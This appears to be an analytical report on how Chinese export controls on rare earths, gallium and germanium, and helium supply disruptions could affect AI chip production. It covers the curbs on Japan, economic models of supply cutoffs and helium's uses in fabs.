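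By February 2026, two North American companies that make yttrium coatings had temporarily paused production, executives told Reuters. One of them was turning away smaller and overseas customers to save material for larger ones, including engine makers. A third firm in the supply chain had run out and stopped selling products with yttrium oxide. These are the clearest cases of lost production, but the shortage had not yet affected output of chips or jet engines.

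Japan has had a harder time. Reuters' *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* (2026) reports that after a dispute over Taiwan in November 2025, China's exports of dysprosium, terbium and yttrium oxide to Japan stopped, except for a few tiny yttrium shipments. In the first half of 2026, Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium from all sources, 82% less than in the first half of 2024, and none in four of the six months. Yttrium imports fell 74% to 204 tonnes, even though Japan bought from twelve countries and regions besides China. These import figures come from the newspaper Nikkei, by way of TrendForce.

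Other producers could not fill the gap. In the first quarter of 2026, Lynas made 8 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium. China had shipped Japan about 14 tonnes a month in 2024, so Lynas's entire output would have covered less than a fifth of those shipments.

The latest customs figures suggest that politics explains more of Japan's shortage than any lack of material in China. From January to September 2026, China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 a year earlier, according to a Kyodo report relayed by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026). China's total exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, so exports to everyone except Japan rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. Germany and South Korea, home of Samsung and SK hynix, were among the countries that got more.

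The comparison makes 2026 look a little better than it should, because the controls had already cut shipments for much of 2025. Total yttrium oxide exports are still about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average, according to Bloomberg figures in Kern.

The evidence on magnets is mixed. In April 2026 a Japanese maker of chip equipment told Nikkei Business that it had been unable to import any rare-earth magnets from China since November, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc 'siết van' với Nhật Bản* (2026). Yet in May Reuters found that China's total exports of finished magnets to Japan were still normal. These reports can both be true, because most of the magnets are for cars and general industry, so China could refuse a few buyers without noticeably changing the total. The total later fell too, and was 52.2% lower in July and 17.1% lower in August than a year earlier, according to China Economic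 Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

Japanese magnet makers also lack raw material. A customer told Reuters that Shin-Etsu had stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium. Another magnet maker, Proterial, had received no new Chinese licences as of July. Argus estimated in August that Japanese manufacturers could secure only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed, and expected the shortage of heavy rare earths to last until at least 2027, according to Caixin's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare-Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026).

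### Could the curbs stop AI chip production?

As far as public reports show, no leading-edge fab has halted production for lack of a rare earth since China's controls began in April 2025. When China announced its October 2025 rules, Bloomberg wrote that they threatened to stall the chips behind the AI boom. TrendForce noted that month that TSMC lists a failure to obtain key materials among its risks, but companies routinely include many such warnings in their filings.

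Japan offers the best test so far, because China almost completely cut off its direct supply of three important rare earths to the country. As of August 2026, Japan's chip-equipment industry had avoided major disruption, according to TrendForce. AGC, which uses yttrium to coat parts for chipmaking machines, reported no effect on production but was looking for other materials. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes yttrium materials for the same purpose, had so little left that it could hardly export any. It had planned to sell some of its output to chip-equipment customers in China, so China's curbs also hurt those customers.

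In November the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected, according to 王. Kioxia makes flash memory, which involves etching very deep, narrow holes, so a lack of coated parts ought to affect its production fairly early.

A year earlier, Jacobs reported in *The world is running out of yttrium* that industry estimates of yttrium stocks outside China ranged from one to twelve months of consumption. The lower estimates now look too pessimistic, at least for chipmakers, partly because imports continued. Traders may also hold more than they admit. Chi Hin Ling of Argus told Bloomberg that somebody will suddenly offer 100 tonnes at $1 million a tonne in a market that everyone thinks is thin.

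Fabs have never had to do without Chinese yttrium, so none of this proves that they can. Exports continued to most countries, and Japanese companies have been using up their stocks. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan was months away from running out of yttrium. The Japanese government denied it, but it doesn't publish the size of its reserves, so outsiders can't check. A complete and lasting cutoff would probably affect coating suppliers first, then makers of spare parts, then fabs. Taiwan would be exposed even without a ban aimed at it, since it gets its rare earths mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan.

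A loss of new tools would do less immediate damage. If a chipmaker planned to raise its output of AI processors by 50% over a year using new machines and none arrived, at the end of the year it would still be making two-thirds of what it had planned. A delay of a few weeks, like the one ASML reportedly feared, would reduce output far less. The shortfall would grow if the cutoff continued, because demand for AI chips keeps rising and old machines need spare parts.

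Rare-earth curbs are therefore much more likely to slow the growth of AI chip production than to stop it. Yttrium is the main possible exception, because the truce between Washington and Beijing never covered its export licensing and Lynas does not expect to produce any until 2028.

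## What losing a cheap input costs: gallium, germanium and the economic models

The United States uses about $11 million worth of gallium a year. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024), a US Geological Survey (USGS) report, estimated that losing China's gallium exports for a year would cost the American economy $3.1 billion, nearly 300 times that amount. In December 2024, weeks after the report came out, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States and kept the ban in force until November 2025. Economists can therefore compare the estimate with what followed, although the actual ban was much leakier than the modelled cutoff.

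### Two metals that come with something else

Gallium is mined only as a by-product. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of it per tonne on average, according to Schnebele. An alumina refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves along with the aluminium. The refinery crystallises the alumina and reuses the liquid, so gallium builds up in it. If the refinery has a recovery circuit, the liquid passes through a resin that binds the gallium (ion exchange). The plant then washes the gallium off and turns it into metal about 99.99% pure. Other companies, many of them outside China, purify this metal further for chipmaking.

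Smelters leach most germanium from the residues of zinc production, and some producers extract it from coal ash. China's hold on germanium is weaker than its hold on gallium. The consultancy Project Blue estimates that China accounted for 68.6% of germanium supply in 2025, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). Canada, Belgium and Russia also produce germanium, and US firms recover it from scrap lenses and optical fibre.

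Gallium and germanium supply responds weakly to price because owners run alumina refineries and zinc smelters for their main products. At the Chinese price of about $290 a kilogram in June 2026, the gallium in a tonne of bauxite was worth less than $15 even if a plant could recover all of it, so no refinery would process more bauxite for the gallium. Owners may add recovery circuits if the price rises, but these take time to build.

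Nassar and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in output for each 1% change in price, is 0.40 for gallium and 0.69 for germanium. A 10% higher price therefore brings only about 4% more gallium within a year. Over a longer period the response could be much larger. Akimitsu points out that Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. He cites a 2016 assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current output.

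Problems with the main product can also reduce the supply of a by-product, however high the by-product's price. The IEA reports that the fees zinc smelters earn for treating ore have turned negative, and smelters now rely more on selling by-products. If a zinc smelter closes, its germanium production stops as well.

### What they do around an AI processor

Integrated circuits account for 73% of US gallium consumption, and lasers, light-emitting diodes and other optical devices for 26%. In an AI data centre, gallium nitride is useful for power conversion. Electricity arrives at high voltage, and converters lower it in several steps to the roughly one volt that a processor runs on. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and withstand higher voltages, so converters built with them waste less power and take up less space. Without gallium nitride, a data centre could still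 run on silicon converters, but less efficiently.

Optical links are harder to change because many short links use gallium arsenide lasers. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide at some wavelengths, but the light-emitting layers of indium phosphide lasers usually contain some gallium. Indium phosphide wafers were also in short supply in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double*.

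Germanium raises the refractive index of an optical fibre's core, which keeps the light inside it. Processors contain germanium too. Chipmakers use germane gas to grow thin layers of silicon-germanium in advanced transistors, partly because the layers strain the neighbouring silicon and help charge move through it faster. The amounts are tiny. A layer 50 nanometres thick across a whole 300-millimetre wafer would contain less than 20 milligrams of germanium even if it were pure. At $5,000 a kilogram, that much germanium costs about ten cents, while a finished leading-edge wafer sells for well over $10,000.

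### How concentrated is the supply?

Akimitsu's study compares the different inputs to AI on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one supplier's share in percent, so a monopolist scores 100², or 10,000. A supplier with 90% of the market contributes 8,100, and a single rival with the other 10% adds only 100. In 2025 China produced about 900 of the world's 909 tonnes of primary gallium, so its share contributes 9,803 points. Russia and Japan together add less than one point, and the total rounds to 9,804.

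US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Akimitsu puts the use of leading AI models at about 1,150 and cloud computing at 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, and rare-earth processing and advanced chip packaging both score 8,100. Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from AI services back towards raw materials. This is only roughly true, because copper mining scores 1,206 and EUV lithography machines, all made by ASML, score 10,000.

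The pattern is more regular within a single mineral. In each case below, mining is more geographically concentrated than ore in the ground, and refining is more concentrated than mining.

| Mineral | Reserves (HHI) | Mining (HHI) | Refining (HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |

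China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves, for example, but processes 93% of its graphite. Akimitsu argues from such gaps that most of the concentration comes from where companies and governments built plants, and that policy can therefore change it. Gallium has no deposits of its own and so no reserve figure, but it fits the argument well because bauxite is common and contains more than a million tonnes of it. The rare-earth refining score is a little out of date because it is based on a Chinese share of 90%. The more recent figure for magnet rare earths is 85%, which would contribute 7,225 to the score.

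The comparison between AI models and gallium is weaker than it looks, because Akimitsu counts companies for models and countries for minerals. In July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and American models accounted for 33%. Counted by country, model use would score about 5,400 on the index instead of 1,150. Countries are still the right unit for studying export controls, but a country-level index gives the same score to a country with one gallium producer as to one with twenty competing producers.

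The index also depends on whether it is calculated from producing countries or from the countries a buyer imports from. From 2021 to 2024 the United States got 28% of its gallium metal from Canada, 22% from Japan, 18% from China and 16% from Germany. Those four shares give an index of about 1,850, just above the US threshold, compared with 9,804 by country of production. Neither figure reflects stocks, idle plants or substitutes.

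### Why the price matters so little

Suppose a product's cost per unit is the sum of what the maker spends on each input:

C = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Here p is the price of an input and x is the amount that goes into one unit. If the first input's price rises by Δp₁ and the recipe stays the same, the cost rises by x₁Δp₁. Dividing by C gives the proportional increase:

ΔC / C = θ₁ × (Δp₁ / p₁), where θ₁ = p₁x₁ / C

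The cost share, θ₁, is the fraction of the unit cost spent on that input. If an input has a cost share of 0.1%, tripling its price (a 200% increase) adds 0.2% to the cost of the product, or less if the maker can switch to a cheaper recipe.

Real cost shares are often about this small. Rare earths make up an estimated 0.088% of what US chipmakers spend on materials and other purchased inputs, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026). The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car.

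This reasoning assumes that the maker can still buy the input at some price. If it can't, the damage depends on substitution. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more easily other inputs can take the place of the scarce one. In a common type of production function, if supply of an input falls to a fraction m of its usual level and the other inputs stay the same, output changes from Q₀ to Q:

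Q / Q₀ = [(1 − θ) + θ × m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Take an input with a cost share of 0.1% and cut its supply by 80%, so that m is 0.2. The formula gives these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 80% |

The cost share is the same in every row, but the loss ranges from trivial to severe depending on σ. Estimating the loss from a cutoff therefore requires a good estimate of σ, which nobody has for most of these materials.

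Users can adapt to a shortage more easily over time, but a fab has few options in the first months. Akimitsu finds that users mostly respond to scarcity by using less of a material in each product, and only rarely by dropping it. Rare-earth use per unit is almost 30% lower than in 2010. A person at one optics company told Reuters, in an article carried by Kitco, that the company had halved its germanium use in 18 months by switching materials in some products. But Jessica DeGroote Nelson of Edmund Optics said in the same article that germanium has no one-to-one substitute and that using other materials requires redesigns.

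### The USGS forecast

Nassar and colleagues modelled a year in which China stopped all its net exports of gallium, germanium or both, to every country. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They remove China's net exports from the market outside China. For gallium, these were 159 tonnes in 2022, out of world production of 638 tonnes. They then estimate how much of the gap existing stocks, idle plants and higher prices would close.
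2. They assume that US supply falls by the same percentage as supply in the rest of the world outside China.
3. They put the shortage into a table of what 405 US industries buy from one another. A computer then searches for the pattern of production closest to the original one that uses no more gallium than is available.

Only the part of an industry's output that contains the metal shrinks directly. The industry's suppliers and customers then lose business too.

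The price in the model rises until buyers want no more than the remaining supply. Nassar and colleagues estimate the price elasticity of demand for gallium at −0.53. A fall in quantity of 39.5% then requires the price to rise by this factor:

P′ / P = (1 − 0.395)^(1/−0.53) ≈ 2.6

| Metal cut off | Price outside China | Quantity outside China | Loss of US GDP | Low and high cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
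| Gallium | About 2.6 times as high | Down 39.5% | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | Up 26% | Down 5.5% | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | As above | As above | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

Losing germanium does less damage than losing gallium because the rest of the world produces more germanium and has larger stocks of it, which alone could make up for losing 58% of China's net exports. The combined loss is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate losses because both shortages would hurt some of the same industries.

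Higher prices cause only 6.1% of the gallium loss. The rest comes from products that companies can't make, as expected from the cost-share argument. The chip industry accounts for nearly half of the total loss, and many other industries each account for a small share.

The model leaves out devices that foreign companies could no longer make and sell to Americans. This matters for AI because data centres get much of their optical equipment from Asia. The model also treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, although a shortage of high-purity metal could continue after ordinary metal became available.

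### What happened after the ban

According to Schnebele's figures, US gallium consumption rose slightly, from 18,700 kilograms in 2024 to 19,000 in 2025. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, and their average price rose by about a third, from $439 to $580 a kilogram. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 152,000 to 110,000 kilograms, but US firms used the extra metal to make more wafers themselves.

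Kumar and Kotasthane concluded from this record in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (August 2026) that China had failed to gain lasting leverage over the United States. They attribute much of this to diversification, since American buyers had been moving to Canadian, Japanese and German suppliers even before the ban. China's share of US gallium metal imports fell from about 55% in 2016 to 2019 to 18% in 2021 to 2024.

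That probably overstates the role of diversification. The United States imported 25 tonnes of gallium metal in 2025, but countries outside China produced only about 9 tonnes of primary gallium in total. At least 16 tonnes must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or China, either directly after the ban ended or through another country. Some companies redirected shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), which relayed a Reuters report. Kumar and Kotasthane also acknowledge that companies can get around a ban on exports to a single country this way.

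So the ban did not properly test the USGS forecast, which assumed that nobody outside China could buy Chinese gallium. But buyers in Japan, Germany and Canada could still get it under licence, and the United States could buy from them.

The response to the ban suggests that gallium users are less sensitive to price than they are in the model. At the model's elasticity of −0.53, the rise in the average import price in 2025 should have cut US consumption by about 14%. Consumption instead rose by 2%, though growing demand for products that contain gallium may explain part of the difference.

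Prices outside China went well beyond the forecast. In June 2023, before the controls, gallium cost $240 a kilogram in China, according to Schnebele, and 2.6 times that is about $620. By early March 2026 the price had reached about $2,100, Tom's Hardware reported. On 17 June gallium cost $2,250 to $2,650 in Rotterdam, about eight times the Chinese price, according to the pricing agency Fastmarkets, quoted in *Γάλλιο* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Days later a seller got $2,925 for metal bound for Japan's electronics and chip industry, the newspaper reported. Chipmakers can pay ten times the Chinese price because gallium is such a small part of their costs.

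These increases came after China had suspended its ban on US buyers, so the ban can't be the main cause. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The licensing system, which applies to every destination and stayed in force throughout, is a more likely cause. Demand is also growing, with S&P Global expecting it to rise by about 12% a year through 2030, and chipmakers have been building up stocks.

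Germanium is harder to judge because the USGS does not publish US consumption. Imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, to 7,000 kilograms, while imports of germanium dioxide rose from 11,000 to 17,000 kilograms. Kumar and Kotasthane think consumption probably held up, helped by recycling and metal that companies had bought earlier. Makers of infrared lenses have clearly struggled, however. One told Reuters that many customers would pay current prices but there wasn't enough material to sell them.

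The forecast also underestimated the rise in germanium prices. By January 2026 the international wholesale price of high-purity germanium was 2.2 times its level three years earlier, even though China never cut off all its exports.

### The IMF's rare-earth model

Bogmans and colleagues estimate the cost of losing rare earths in two ways. The simpler measure, "value added at risk", adds up the value added by industries that use rare earths or rare-earth magnets, counting only the estimated share of each industry's output that contains any. Value added is the value of the output minus the cost of bought-in inputs. A product counts in full however little rare earth it contains, so if a $100,000 truck has a rare-earth catalyst in its exhaust, the whole truck counts as exposed.

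By this measure, $155 billion of US value added was at risk in 2017, or 0.8% of GDP. The figure was 0.4% of GDP in France and 2.5% in Germany, which has a much larger car industry. Magnets accounted for about 70% of the US total.

The measure overstates the loss by assuming that all exposed production stops and nobody finds a substitute, but it also understates it by leaving out the companies that sell to the exposed industries or buy from them. So Bogmans and colleagues also build a model of the whole economy, in which industries buy from each other and prices and wages adjust. In this model, they cut the supply of rare earths and magnets by 80% and let it recover slowly.

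The results depend almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.015, which the authors consider realistic for the first year, GDP falls by 1.8% in Japan, 1.5% in the United States and 1.2% in Germany. With an elasticity of 0.8, which they use for periods longer than five years, the average loss is 0.006%. Keeping only the elasticity between rare earths and other inputs low reproduces about 97% of the difference.

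The United States loses more than Germany in this comparison, although less of its economy is directly exposed. Its car industry has stronger links to other industries and relies more on bought-in parts, and its output falls by 9%, against 5.8% in Germany. But the order changes when GDP is adjusted for price changes, with losses of 2.3% in Japan, 2.1% in Germany and 1.5% in the United States.

Two assumptions deserve caution. Bogmans and colleagues chose the elasticities themselves because there is little evidence on short-run substitution. They also use American data for all six countries they study, which assumes that a given industry depends on rare earths to the same degree in each country.

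The 1.5% figure is not an upper limit. If an industry had to use its inputs in fixed proportions, its output would fall by the same percentage as its supply of rare earths. If the shortage hit all users equally, US car production would drop by 80% rather than 9%.

### From $3 billion to $6.5 trillion

The most widely quoted estimate is much larger. The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 rare-earth controls, if fully implemented, could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The controls, now suspended, would have applied even to some foreign-made goods whose value was little more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). The car industry accounts for up to $3 trillion of the total, according to *Study*, a summary by the US National Association of Manufacturers.

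| Estimate | What happens | What it measures | Room to adapt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassar and colleagues | China's gallium exports stop for a year | US GDP | Some | $3.1 billion (0.013%) |
| Bogmans and colleagues, value added at risk | All output containing rare earths stops | US value added | None | $155 billion (0.8% of GDP) |
| Bogmans and colleagues, full model | Rare-earth supply falls by 80% | US GDP | Almost none | 1.5% |
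| Bogmans and colleagues, full model | Rare-earth supply falls by 80% | GDP, average of six countries | A lot | 0.006% |
| IEA | October 2025 rare-earth controls apply in full | Value of production outside China | None | $6.5 trillion a year |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The IEA counts the full sale value of goods across the world outside China, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage. A $40,000 car adds $40,000 to a total like the IEA's, even if the carmaker added only $10,000 of that value. The IEA figure also measures how much production depends on rare earths, not how much would stop, so news reports that present it as the cost of China's controls are misleading.

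The materials also differ in their uses. Gallium goes mainly into certain chips and optical devices, whereas nearly half the output of the US motor industry contains rare earths or magnets. Cutting off all the rare earths together also does more harm than cutting them off one at a time, because a magnet maker short of dysprosium can't switch to terbium if that is missing too. Bogmans and colleagues say this is a main reason their estimated losses are about ten times those in a later USGS study, which removed one mineral at a time.

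The gap between 1.5% and 0.006%, a factor of more than 200, comes from the assumption about substitution, not from the material or the definition of GDP. For a cutoff lasting a few months, the pessimistic end is more plausible because factories can't redesign motors or test new materials that quickly, but it becomes less plausible the longer the cutoff lasts. The experience with gallium also suggests that real restrictions tend to be evaded, and none of these models allows for smuggling or resale through another country.

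None of the estimates is much use for predicting the supply of AI accelerators. Only about 5% of output in the computer, electronics and optical industry contains rare earths, so the IMF results are mostly about cars. The USGS model centres on chips, but it assumes that gallium devices have the same mix of customers as chips in general. It therefore spreads the losses over makers of toys, cars and office equipment, but a shortage of gallium arsenide lasers would hurt data centres especially.

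## How helium is captured, shipped and used in a fab

Helium is a by-product, like gallium, but it is much harder to store and ship. Producers separate it from natural gas, cool it until it turns liquid at about four degrees above absolute zero, and send it overseas in insulated containers that slowly warm up on the way.

### From gas field to liquid helium

Uranium and thorium in the Earth's crust give off helium as they decay. Some of it collects in the same underground traps as natural gas, though only a few gas fields contain enough to be worth extracting, according to Pilgrim and Stockman's *Invisible materials*, an article by two managers at the gas supplier Linde. Qatar's gas contains only about 0.04% helium, so a cubic metre of helium takes roughly 2,500 cubic metres of natural gas. Extraction pays because Qatar already cools the gas to make liquefied natural gas (LNG), and that does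 much of the separating:

1. Cleaning. The plant removes carbon dioxide, water and other impurities that would freeze and block the equipment.
2. Liquefying the natural gas. At about −162°C methane turns liquid. Helium stays a gas, along with some nitrogen and a little methane, so the leftover gas is far richer in helium than the original.
3. Separation. More cooling condenses most of the nitrogen and methane. This leaves crude helium, which in the United States is 60% to 80% pure.
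4. Purification. Further steps raise the purity to at least 99.997%, the standard known as Grade-A.
5. Liquefying the helium. At −269°C the helium itself turns liquid and shrinks to less than 1/700 of its volume as a gas.

Fabs usually purify the helium again on site, from parts per billion of impurities to parts per trillion.

Helium extraction units at an LNG plant process only the gas left over from making LNG, so helium output stops when the plant stops, even if the units are undamaged. Air Products, an American gas company, supplied these units for all 14 LNG production lines at Ras Laffan in Qatar, according to Digital Refining's *Air Products to build a helium plant for RasGas*.

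Algeria's helium production fell without any shutdown because the country began sending more of its natural gas to Europe through undersea pipelines, which left less for the plants that extract helium (Goodin, 2026, *Helium*, a US Geological Survey yearbook chapter). Australia's only helium plant closed in late 2023 because its gas supply ran out.

American producers depend less on LNG. Many extract helium from natural gas bound for pipelines, and some smaller plants separate it with membranes or adsorbent beds instead of extreme cold. A few new projects drill for helium where there is little or no natural gas.

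### Who produces and sells it

The US Geological Survey estimates that the world produced about 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, measured as a gas.

| Country | Output in 2025 (million cubic metres) |
|---|---|
| United States | 81 |
| Qatar | 63 |
| Russia | 18 |
| Algeria | 11 |
| Canada | 6 |
| China | 3 |
| Poland | 3 |

The American figure includes some helium extracted in Canada and purified in the United States. The US consumed about 51 million cubic metres and exported 38 million. Russian helium goes mostly to Asian buyers such as China and India because the United States and the European Union ban its import.

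Much of the world's spare helium production capacity can't be used on demand. Goodin put capacity at 360 million cubic metres a year in 2023, when output was 173 million. Algerian plants, for example, were short of gas, and a fire and an explosion had delayed Russia's large Amur plant for years.

Chipmakers in Asia have had even fewer suppliers than the table suggests. The consultant Richard Brook told CBS News, in *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, that chip plants in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had traditionally approved only two sources, Qatar and Exxon. CBS also reports that most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. That may be slightly exaggerated, because Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts Wyoming as a whole at 20% of world supply, which would be about 38 million cubic metres,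 or a little under half of US output.

Six companies make most helium sales to users. They include Air Liquide, Linde, Air Products and Messer, which buy helium from producers and deliver it to users, both under long-term contracts. Spot sales are normally about 2% of the market, according to the consultant Phil Kornbluth, quoted in Chan (2026), *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*. A fab that loses its contracted supply therefore has very little uncommitted helium to bid for.

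### Why containers are a bottleneck

Liquid helium travels in a tank surrounded by a vacuum and layers of insulation, inside a frame that fits on an ordinary truck or container ship. Some heat still gets in, so the liquid slowly boils and the pressure rises until a relief valve opens and lets gas escape. Chan reports that a container can hold its helium for 35 to 48 days before this happens.

Pilgrim and Stockman write that delivery from producer to user often takes several months, which is longer than that limit. This could happen if distributors move the liquid into other tanks along the way or accept some loss, since a container that passes the limit starts to vent but does not empty at once.

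A standard liquid helium container costs about $1 million and carries around 40,000 litres, which makes roughly 30,000 cubic metres of gas. At the 2025 base price of about $12 a cubic metre, that helium is worth about $360,000. The container costs nearly three times as much as its cargo, so distributors have little reason to keep many spares.

At that size, Qatar's 2025 output would fill about 2,100 containers. If a round trip to Asia takes three months, each container makes four trips a year, so the trade needs about 525 of them. About 200 containers, more than a third of that rough estimate, were stuck in the Middle East in March 2026, after war had halted Qatari production.

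A producer with spare helium can't ship it overseas as a liquid until suitable containers arrive. Containers that have been empty for a long time must also be cooled again before filling, which uses up helium. Politics can also take containers out of use. In November 2023, Russian courts ordered the seizure of 13 of Linde's liquid helium containers in a contract dispute.

### Underground storage and the federal reserve

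Companies that store helium for more than a few months keep it underground as a gas. Rock salt is dense enough to hold even helium, so engineers dissolve a cavern in a salt deposit and pump the gas in. Air Liquide keeps pure helium 1,300 metres down at Gronau-Epe in Germany and uses brine to adjust the cavern's volume, according to Meccanica Plus' *Helium storage facility Air Liquide*. The company said the cavern could hold more than a year's worth of the helium it buys.

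In July 2025, Linde opened a larger cavern at Beaumont, Texas, and called it one of only three helium salt caverns in the world (Linde, 2025). Air Products uses the third, also at Beaumont. Some news reports place one of the three in Russia, apparently omitting the Air Products cavern.

Linde's cavern can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet of helium, or about 83 million cubic metres. That is as much as the United States produces in a year and about twice what the world's chipmakers use. Linde does not say how full the cavern is, but *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, by Petroni and Orru, gives an estimate by Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's that caverns contain more helium than the chip industry uses in a year.

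Helium stored in caverns can make up for lost production, but not for a shortage of containers. Someone still has to pump the gas out, purify it if necessary, liquefy it and ship it to Asia. The slowest of those steps limits how fast a cavern can supply fabs.

The US government once owned the largest store of helium. It started a helium programme in 1925 to supply the military, and from 1962 to 1973 it bought large amounts of crude helium and stored them in the Cliffside gas field near Amarillo, Texas. Congress ordered the sale of much of this helium in 1996, and in 2013 it ordered the government to dispose of the rest, including the field.

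The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group for chipmakers, asked the government to keep delaying the sale of the Federal Helium System. It warned in *SIA Comments to USGS Request for Comment on Helium Supply Risks* (2023) that a change of owner could shut the system down for a long time. Air Products sued to stop the sale, but a court let it go ahead. Messer, a German gas company, made the top bid in January 2024 and completed the purchase that June. The sale raised $460 million, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Helium System sale provides $460 million to U.S. Treasury* (2024). According to gasworld's *Sale of Federal Helium System generates $460m for US Treasury*, Messer got the stored helium, the field and its wells, and a 423-mile pipeline for crude helium.

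The sale took no helium off the market, and the reserve was far from an ideal stockpile. It held about 90 million cubic metres at the end of 2023, some of it privately owned, and lost 6.7 million that year, more than Canada produces in a year. But the government now has no helium stockpile, so it can no longer release helium to chipmakers or hospitals in a shortage. In October 2026 the Department of Energy said it would add helium to its list of critical materials.

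### Cooling a wafer from behind

Helium is harder to replace in cooling than in its other uses. An etching machine works in a near-vacuum, with too little gas to carry away the plasma's heat. The wafer sits on an electrostatic chuck, a cooled plate that holds it with static electricity, but the two surfaces touch only at their highest points. Without gas between them, most of the heat would have to leave as radiation, and the wafer would need to get hotter than 500°C to lose it that way, according to Enigmatic Consulting's *HDP Reactor Implementation Issues*.

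Helium fills the gap:

1. A robot puts the wafer on the chuck, and a voltage pulls it flat.
2. Helium flows through small holes in the chuck into the thin space behind the wafer, at roughly 1% of atmospheric pressure.
3. The plasma heats the wafer. Helium atoms pick up the heat and carry it to the chuck, and coolant inside the chuck takes it away.
4. When etching ends, the machine pumps out the helium and releases the wafer.

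The difference in temperature between wafer and chuck depends on the heat arriving on each square metre, q, and on how well the helium layer passes it on, h:

ΔT = q / h

Suppose the plasma delivers 1,000 watts to a 300-millimetre wafer, or about 14,000 watts per square metre. If the helium transfers 500 watts per square metre to the chuck for each degree of temperature difference between the two, a plausible value at this pressure, the wafer stays about 28°C hotter than the chuck.

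The wafer's temperature affects how fast the plasma etches. A patent on the technique, *Optimization of dry etching through the control of helium backside pressure*, describes keeping the wafer between −20°C and 60°C. The temperature also has to be even across the wafer, or some features end up deeper than others. Some helium always leaks out at the wafer's edge, and the resulting drop in pressure can make the cooling uneven, as McInerney (2014) explains in *A Fast Numerical Method for Determining the Pressure Distribution in Electrostatic Chucks*.

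Helium suits this job because its atoms are light and move fast, so they carry heat quickly. At ordinary pressure it conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and nearly nine times as well as argon. Its advantage is smaller behind a wafer, where the gas is so thin that atoms often cross the gap without hitting one another. Helium is also inert, so any that leaks into the chamber doesn't react with the wafer or the etching gases.

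### Helium's other jobs

Many machines have a load lock, a small chamber that lets wafers in and out without filling the whole machine with air. Wafers can come out of processing hot, and helium in the load lock cools them quickly before the door opens.

Helium also goes directly into some plasmas. It dilutes the etching gas and keeps the plasma steady, according to *Introduction to Plasma Etching* (2017), a lecture by the toolmaker Lam Research. In deposition, helium can carry the chemicals that form a film. Some of these are liquids at room temperature, so the machine passes helium through or over the liquid to carry its vapour to the wafer. The helium doesn't react with the vapour. Fabs also use helium to purge some equipment of air and leftover chemicals.

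Leak detection relies on the small size of helium atoms. A technician pumps air out of a chamber and sprays helium around the seals. Helium passes through any gap, and an instrument connected to the vacuum pump detects it. Air contains only about five parts per million of helium, so even a tiny leak is easy to detect.

### Does helium cool EUV machines?

The gas inside ASML's EUV lithography machines is mainly hydrogen, at about 1/20,000 of atmospheric pressure, according to *EUV-induced hydrogen plasma*, a paper by van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, most of whom work at ASML. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, by contrast, calls helium the only gas suitable for cooling these machines.

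Every gas absorbs some EUV light, so a perfect vacuum would be best in theory, but the mirrors need constant cleaning. Hydrogen absorbs little of the light, and the light turns some of it into reactive fragments that clean the mirrors. Helium is inert, so it couldn't do this.

*EUV tools* (Landoni, Succi and colleagues, 2015) lists hydrogen, nitrogen, argon and very clean dry air as the most common gases in the scanner and its light source. Helium may still have minor uses inside the machine, but nothing in these accounts suggests it is the main coolant.

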